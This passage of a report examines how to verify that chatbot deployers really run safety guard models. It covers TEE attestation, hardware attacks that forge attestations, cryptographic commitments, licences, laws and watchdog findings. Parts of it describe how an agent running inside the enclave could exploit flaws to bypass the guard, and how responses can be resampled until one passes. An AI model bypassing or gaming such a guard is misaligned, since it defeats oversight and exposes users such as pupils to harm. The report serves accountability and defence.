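Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, partly because the guard makes mistakes. The guard also has to be public, so a deployer can look for its weaknesses and have its own chatbot exploit them. They give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way and still presents a valid proof. A deployer could also generate several answers to one message and send whichever passes, since the proof doesn't show how many were generated.

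If the deployer's chatbot is an agent that can run commands inside the TEE, it could also exploit a flaw in f to bypass the guard, and the hardware would still report the correct m. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the deployer load only written instructions for the agent, not programs.

In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The program f sent it text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The attestation therefore showed that f made the right request and used the reply, but not which weights produced it. The company hosting the model could have run a quantised copy or a different model, and an auditor would need statistical tests to find out. Running the guard inside the enclave would close this gap, but it could be slow. Schnabl and colleagues got only 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) a second from a model of about the same size in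 a Nitro Enclave.

Jin and colleagues also put their agent on Telegram, where users could ask for a proof at any point in the conversation. Each requested proof covers only one response, so the deployer could answer everyone else from an ordinary server with no guard, and has a reason to because the enclave costs more. The Telegram version also leaves the user's message out of the hash, so d depends only on the response. A proof attached to "Yes, that's fine" would be equally valid whatever the user had asked.

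If every response carried a proof that covered the message too, and the pupil's device blocked any response without one, the deployer couldn't treat people who ask for proofs differently from everyone else. But the deployer writes the app on the pupil's device and could leave out the check. The school could check the proofs on its own network instead, if the app let it see the messages.

A user may also check one computer and talk to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an internet connection. None of them stopped an attacker from sending a client's data to a malicious server while the client verified a genuine one. The weakness affected a system Meta built for WhatsApp. Proof-of-Guardrail is less exposed because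 it ties each proof to one response, and a genuine copy of f won't attest to a response that another machine wrote. But the malicious machine could still read the pupil's messages.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the hardware signing only true measurements. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published several ways to make Intel's and AMD's server chips produce false measurements, or to steal the secrets used for signing.

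In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory to observe the data passing between them. The memory was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text. This let them match encrypted values to known ones and work out the key that Intel's attestation relies on. With the key, they could sign a false attestation for any program, even one running outside a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors while running a language model application without TEE protection. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup.

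*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for reducing the risk from physical attacks, says that fixing the encryption would take new hardware. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to address the attack, because it doesn't design its TEE to withstand people with physical access. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

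An attacker can also tamper with the memory instead of only watching it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts that makes the memory ignore chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The memory's encryption doesn't reveal that the latest write is missing. On Intel's TDX, they used this to replace the measurement of a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) with that of a trusted one, and the hardware signed the false measurement. In the homework app, an attacker could use this method to run a weakened guard that reports the published guard's m.

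The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that an attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician or contractor could get this access, or that someone could install the attack device before delivery.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that uses only software and doesn't involve opening the machine. While the server is starting up, the attack redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, such as a graphics card. The start-up checks pass, but some protections are never in place. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one,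 so the malicious machine's attestations described the harmless one. They needed control of the server's start-up firmware and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. AMD listed a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers the update that customers install in December.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted the secret seed used to derive the attestation signing key from an older generation of AMD server chips. Anyone with that seed may be able to produce a convincing attestation without the TEE.

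These attacks matter more for a guard model when the deployer owns the server. The deployer is the suspect here, whereas most people who use TEEs want protection from the cloud company. If the homework app runs on its own server, its staff can install an interposer, change the firmware and take as long as they like. If it rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company, its staff can do none of this without help, and *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. A verifier should therefore check where the server is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that the hardware is in a secure cloud, and that others accept attestations only from particular processors.

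The attacks above targeted Intel's and AMD's technology, whereas Jin and colleagues relied on AWS's. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) points out that Nitro users must assume that AWS's hypervisor behaves correctly. That assumption is hard to accept for a bank that wants to keep secrets from AWS, but it is less of a problem for a parent who suspects the homework app, since AWS has little reason to help a small customer hide a raised threshold.

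### Binding a test result to a model

Proof-of-Guardrail shows that a guard ran, but not how well it works. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to connect a test result to the model that people use. The auditor doesn't want to reveal the test, because the developer could train the model on it, and the developer may not want to reveal the weights. So both send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The signed statement then goes into a public log.

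When someone later sends the model a message, another TEE loads the weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the audited one. It signs a statement that links the model, the message, the response and the test result, which for the homework app could be a miss rate of 10%. The deployer couldn't pass the test with the published weights and then switch to others, and it couldn't prepare for test messages it had never seen. But the TEE would also have to hash the policy and the threshold. Otherwise the deployer could take the test with a threshold of 0.5 and then use 0.8 with pupils.

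A TEE can also quantise a model and sign a statement that links the original's hash to the new file's hash. The homework app's engineer could then check that a quantised ShieldGemma 2 came from Google's weights without repeating the conversion. The signed statement doesn't show that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version, though the two also had different limits on text length.

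The prototype was expensive to run. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in a Nitro Enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Most of the gap arises because Nitro Enclaves run models on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version for graphics processors with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. An audit of a few hundred messages is affordable even at the higher price because it happens once, while serving users through a TEE is an ongoing expense.

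To avoid relying on a single hardware maker, the auditor can repeat the process on several makers' TEEs and let users choose which attestation to trust. But one broken TEE would be enough to leak the test or the weights.

### Binding a policy against later changes

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) set out to give regulators reliable evidence of what an AI agent did. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent gets a request that involves sending a patient's test results to an insurer. A planning model first turns the request into a policy that lists the expected steps in order, the system functions the agent may use, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. Software inside a TEE then signs a hash of the policy together with the request and the legal texts, to prevent anyone from later swapping the policy for a more permissive one.

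A monitor inside the TEE then compares each action with the policy and blocks any that don't match. It records every decision in a chain of hashes:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of entry i, seqᵢ is that entry's number and ‖ means "joined to". This works like a linked policy record, except that the hardware signs the final hash. A manager who rewrote the history could get a valid signature for it only by running the altered history in the TEE or breaking the hardware.

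In tests on 400 short scenarios, the monitor made no errors when it applied an exact rule, such as one requiring each action to be the next on the list. It was less reliable on privacy law, because it used a language model to judge whether a disclosure was legal. It blocked every illegal disclosure by agents built on Llama and Ministral, and allowed 96% and 90% of their legal ones, respectively. For agents built on Gemma, it blocked 81.8% of illegal disclosures and allowed 92.5% of legal ones.

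For each of these judgements, KNOX signs a hash of the disclosure, the legal text, the judging model's weights, the prompt template and the verdict. An auditor would want much the same record from a guard model. Including the template matters because, as *Safety-Flag* found, swapping two answer letters in a prompt can sharply raise the miss rate without changing any rule.

The extra work added less than 1% to the running time of the models. That excludes the slowdown from the TEE itself, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7%, citing earlier measurements. They used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with its own TEE, so a deployer no longer has to choose between attestation and reasonable speed, as Schnabl and colleagues did with Nitro. However, Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX only on agents that use tools, not on the version they describe for ordinary chatbots,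 in which a judge assesses messages and answers. They also exclude attacks by people with physical access to the server, and accept that KNOX's guarantees depend on manufacturers fixing flaws like the one behind TEE.fail.

Binding a policy shows only that it hasn't changed since the TEE signed it. If the homework app's policy already has the rule against challenges that "have caused serious injury" when the TEE signs it, every signature will be valid, but new stunts will still get through because they haven't seriously injured anyone yet.

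### Committing to a rule and proving it later

The idea of fixing a rule in advance is older than these systems. In 2017, Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* that organisations making automated decisions publish a cryptographic commitment to their decision rule before they use it. One of their examples was the American visa lottery. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that outsiders can't read the rule, but the organisation can't change it without their noticing. A simple version is:

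C = Hash(policy, k)

The organisation publishes C and keeps the policy and a long random number, k, secret. If C were computed from the policy alone, anyone who suspected that the homework app had changed "could cause" to "have caused" could hash both versions and see which one matched. Including k makes this guessing impossible in practice. A regulator who later gets the policy and k can check them against C, just as they could check a linked policy record against its published hashes.

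For each decision, the organisation then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that the result follows from the committed rule and the person's data without seeing the private inputs. A user could therefore confirm that the organisation had applied the same secret rule to everyone, and a court or regulator could examine whether the rule was fair.

Such a proof for a guard model would show that the published weights and the committed policy produce a given verdict on a given message. A public guard's weights don't need to be hidden, but the deployer may want to hide its additions to the policy or another user's message. The proof doesn't depend on Intel, AMD or AWS, so an interposer can't defeat it.

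The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed, because the prover has to turn the model's billions of multiplications into a form that others can check. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per message, a service with 100,000 messages a day would need more than 1,000 machines running around the clock. Newer methods and smaller guard models should reduce the computation, but it would have to fall enormously before proving every verdict took as little as attesting to it with a TEE.

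A service could prove a random sample of its verdicts instead. Suppose it publishes commitments to each day's messages and verdicts, and an auditor then picks 100 of the messages. The proofs would take about 25 hours on one machine. If the service had secretly raised its threshold in a way that changed 2% of its verdicts, the chance of at least one failed proof would be 87%. The service has to commit before it learns which messages the auditor will pick, because otherwise it could correct those verdicts first.

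The sample contains only messages that the deployer has included, so a deployer that checks two-thirds of its traffic could leave out the other third and every proof would still succeed. To prevent this, the app could give each user a signed receipt for every message, which the user could compare with the published commitments. The proofs also cover only the verdict, so a deployer that logs every verdict but blocks nothing could pass unless it had also committed to the responses it sent.

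## Licences and laws that require changes to be disclosed

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs need the deployer's cooperation, and a deployer that has quietly raised its threshold has no reason to cooperate. A licence or a law could oblige it to disclose the change. These rules come closest:

| Rule | Who has duties | What triggers them | Who gets the information | Who enforces them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
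| Apache 2.0 licence | Anyone who passes on a modified copy | Changing a file | Whoever receives the copy | The copyright holder |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most powerful models | A material change to their safety framework | The public | The state Attorney General |
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that carry or host users' content | A significant change to their terms | Users | National regulators, and the European Commission for the largest platforms |
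| EU AI Act | Anyone who heavily modifies a general-purpose model | The amount of computing used | Mainly regulators and companies that build on the model | The European Commission |
| Consumer law | Almost any business | A misleading claim | Nobody, unless a regulator or court orders it | Regulators and courts |

None of these licences or laws would reliably expose the change if the homework app raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Consumer law is the most likely to apply to a rewritten policy prompt.

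### What licences require

gpt-oss-safeguard's licence, Apache 2.0, requires modified files to "carry prominent notices stating that You changed the files", as quoted in *Satisfying Apache 2.0 section 4.(b) when forking a project*. This duty applies only to people who distribute the files. getstack.dev's *Apache 2.0* lists private use among the things the licence permits. If the homework app retrains gpt-oss-safeguard and runs it on its own server, pupils get answers but no copy of the model, so the app doesn't have to tell anyone.

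A volunteer who uploads a converted copy must mark it, but the notice only has to state that the files changed, so an honest conversion and one with a backdoor could carry the same notice. O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0* gives the licence's definition of source material, which includes configuration files, so a redistributor who changed a threshold in a published settings file would have to mark that file too. Deployers usually set their thresholds in their own code, which the licence doesn't cover.

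Google released ShieldGemma 2 under its Gemma Terms of Use, which forbid certain uses and require anyone who distributes the model to pass on those restrictions. The terms also require notices on modified files and count offering the model as a hosted service as distribution. The homework app would therefore probably have to mark its fine-tuned copy, but parents could not read the notice because it would be in a file on the app's server.

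The GNU Affero General Public License, written for ordinary software, requires a company that lets people use a modified version over a network to offer them the modified source code. A guard model licence could include a similar condition, though many companies would probably choose a model without that condition.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they make a "material modification" to it, they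 must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California is also still deciding how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail determines whether the law covers changes to a classifier. If a framework commits a developer only to "use classifiers to block requests for weapons", the developer can raise a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 without amending it. If the framework set a maximum miss rate, a developer that wanted to exceed it would have to amend the framework and justify the change, or risk a penalty for violating the framework.

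The law doesn't cover the homework app, which trains no such model and earns far less. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Even at OpenAI, an edit to the policy on dangerous challenges would fall outside the law, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the preparations. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. All three laws could be vulnerable to federal action. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

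Another California law may come closer to covering the homework app. SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots that interact with minors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It also allows lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm from a violation, or by their parents. The app may not count as a companion chatbot. If it does, an auditor could ask to see the threshold and the policy, but the company could change both the day after the audit.

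### European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires services such as social networks and forums to explain in their terms how they moderate content, including any automated tools they use, and to inform users of significant changes to those terms. If a gaming forum changed its published rules to allow the sale of cheating software, it would probably have to tell its users. It might not have to announce the change if it edited only the policy prompt, because its terms would stay the same. But it might still be breaking the law, because the Act also requires services to apply their published restrictions diligently.

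All but the smallest services must also publish yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A higher threshold might change these figures, but not necessarily for the worse. In the earlier threshold example, overall accuracy improved even though missed violations quadrupled. The homework app's chatbot writes its own answers and doesn't host users' posts, so the Digital Services Act probably doesn't apply to it.

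The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

Few changes to a guard model come close to that level. Kanwat retrained Shieldstral in about 17 minutes on one graphics card. If the card performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the retraining took about 10¹⁸ operations. The guidelines treat roughly 10²³ operations as the minimum for a general-purpose model, and a third of that is over 30,000 times what Kanwat used. Changing a threshold or a policy takes no training, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a change weakens a safeguard.

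Where the AI Act does apply, users may see little of what a company discloses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's requirement to report directly to regulators.

### False safety claims

Consumer law covers small companies too. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and EU law has a similar rule. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text.

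If the homework app's deployer deletes one of OpenAI's six teen policies but still advertises that the app uses them, a regulator could argue that the claim misleads parents. The argument is weaker if the deployer narrows a definition, since OpenAI invites deployers to adapt the policies. It is weaker still if the deployer raises the threshold, because the claim doesn't specify how strict the app will be. Advertising a miss rate of 10% after it had risen to 40% would be the clearest violation.

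Consumer law gives companies a reason to keep their safety claims vague. A company that publishes its miss rate has to update the figure when it changes or risk a lawsuit, while a company that promises only to "take safety seriously" can change almost anything. Enforcement also depends on someone finding the change. Auditors can run tests through ordinary accounts, and a regulator could use the results as evidence, but testing every small app this way is expensive.

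Authorities have also begun to challenge safety claims by large AI developers. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's handling of its own models, not an edited classifier.

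### What watchdogs have found

Outsiders can seldom track changes to the policies and thresholds of guard models, because few deployers publish them. Watchdogs do track leading AI companies' safety frameworks, but these are commitments about how a company will handle dangerous capabilities in its own models, not policies that a classifier applies to content.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such commitments on a public dashboard. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* includes some of its findings. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had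 made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic published the revised policy even though SB 53 would probably not have required it to justify this change. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as much thinner and containing no binding mitigations. The law's duty to justify changes appears to apply to that document rather than to the more detailed policy.

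Comparing versions of a framework would have missed other cases, where the company kept the text but disputed its meaning. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Midas Project believes OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

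Seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. These views could have affected the grades, which ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They matter less for the finding about commitments, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

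Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls their situation requires. This fairly describes how companies use Shieldstral, but this approach leaves the controls to deployers, and SB 53 imposes no equivalent duty on most of them.

Gallagher argues that disclosure and audits achieve little while companies write the standards they are judged by, and wants an independent body to set minimum standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. For guard models, a compromise would be to require companies to publish a miss rate on a common test without dictating the policy or the threshold.

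### Duties on companies that host models

Lawmakers could also put duties on the companies that store models or run them for others. These companies are far fewer than deployers, and they can see some changes that users can't. Hubs could require anyone who uploads a modified guard model to name the original and describe the changes. Zeng and colleagues already advise hubs to show users where a model came from, and a law could make this compulsory. Such a law would help the homework app's engineer, who now has to trust a volunteer's description of a quantised copy, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from lying.

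A company that runs gpt-oss-safeguard for its customers receives the policy prompt with every request. It could record a hash of the prompt whenever it changes, which would provide independent evidence for checking a linked policy record. With a guard model that returns scores, the host wouldn't see the threshold, because the customer's code applies it. The host also wouldn't know whether the customer acted on the verdict. A deployer can avoid using a host by running the model itself.

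Any duty to disclose changes takes staff time, which is a relatively heavy burden for small companies. If a company with three employees edits its policy every week and needs two hours to test and document each edit, the work takes 104 hours a year, or more than two and a half working weeks. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) object to many state AI bills partly because the bills would impose complex and costly administrative processes. They wrote for the venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in lighter rules, but disclosure does burden small companies. SB 53 avoids this by exempting them, which also exempts most of the companies that use open guard models.

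A rule could instead require a notice only when the measured miss rate rises by, say, five percentage points above the last published rate. If the rule compared each version with the one before, a company could avoid notices altogether by taking smaller steps. In the earlier example of a service that moved from a 10% miss rate to 40% in five steps, the first two steps added only 3.2 and 4.2 points, so neither would require a notice on its own. Compared with the published 10%, the total rise after the second step would be 7.4 points, which would require a notice.

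Disclosure can also help attackers. People learn what to try from an announcement that an app no longer blocks a certain kind of stunt, but they learn much less from a higher overall miss rate. SB 53 lets developers redact their documents to protect security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule for policy prompts would let users know that a prompt had changed without revealing the new wording.

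Most users will also ignore the notices. If 10,000 families use the homework app and one in 1,000 opens a notice, ten people will see it, and perhaps none of them will know whether a threshold of 0.6 is reasonable. The Midas Project can follow the commitments of a few large companies, but no watchdog has the staff to read notices from thousands of small apps. A public register in a standard format would let software flag large increases in miss rates, and schools could check the register before buying a product. A deployer that wants to hide an edit will not report it, so regulators would still have to test some products with no reported edits.
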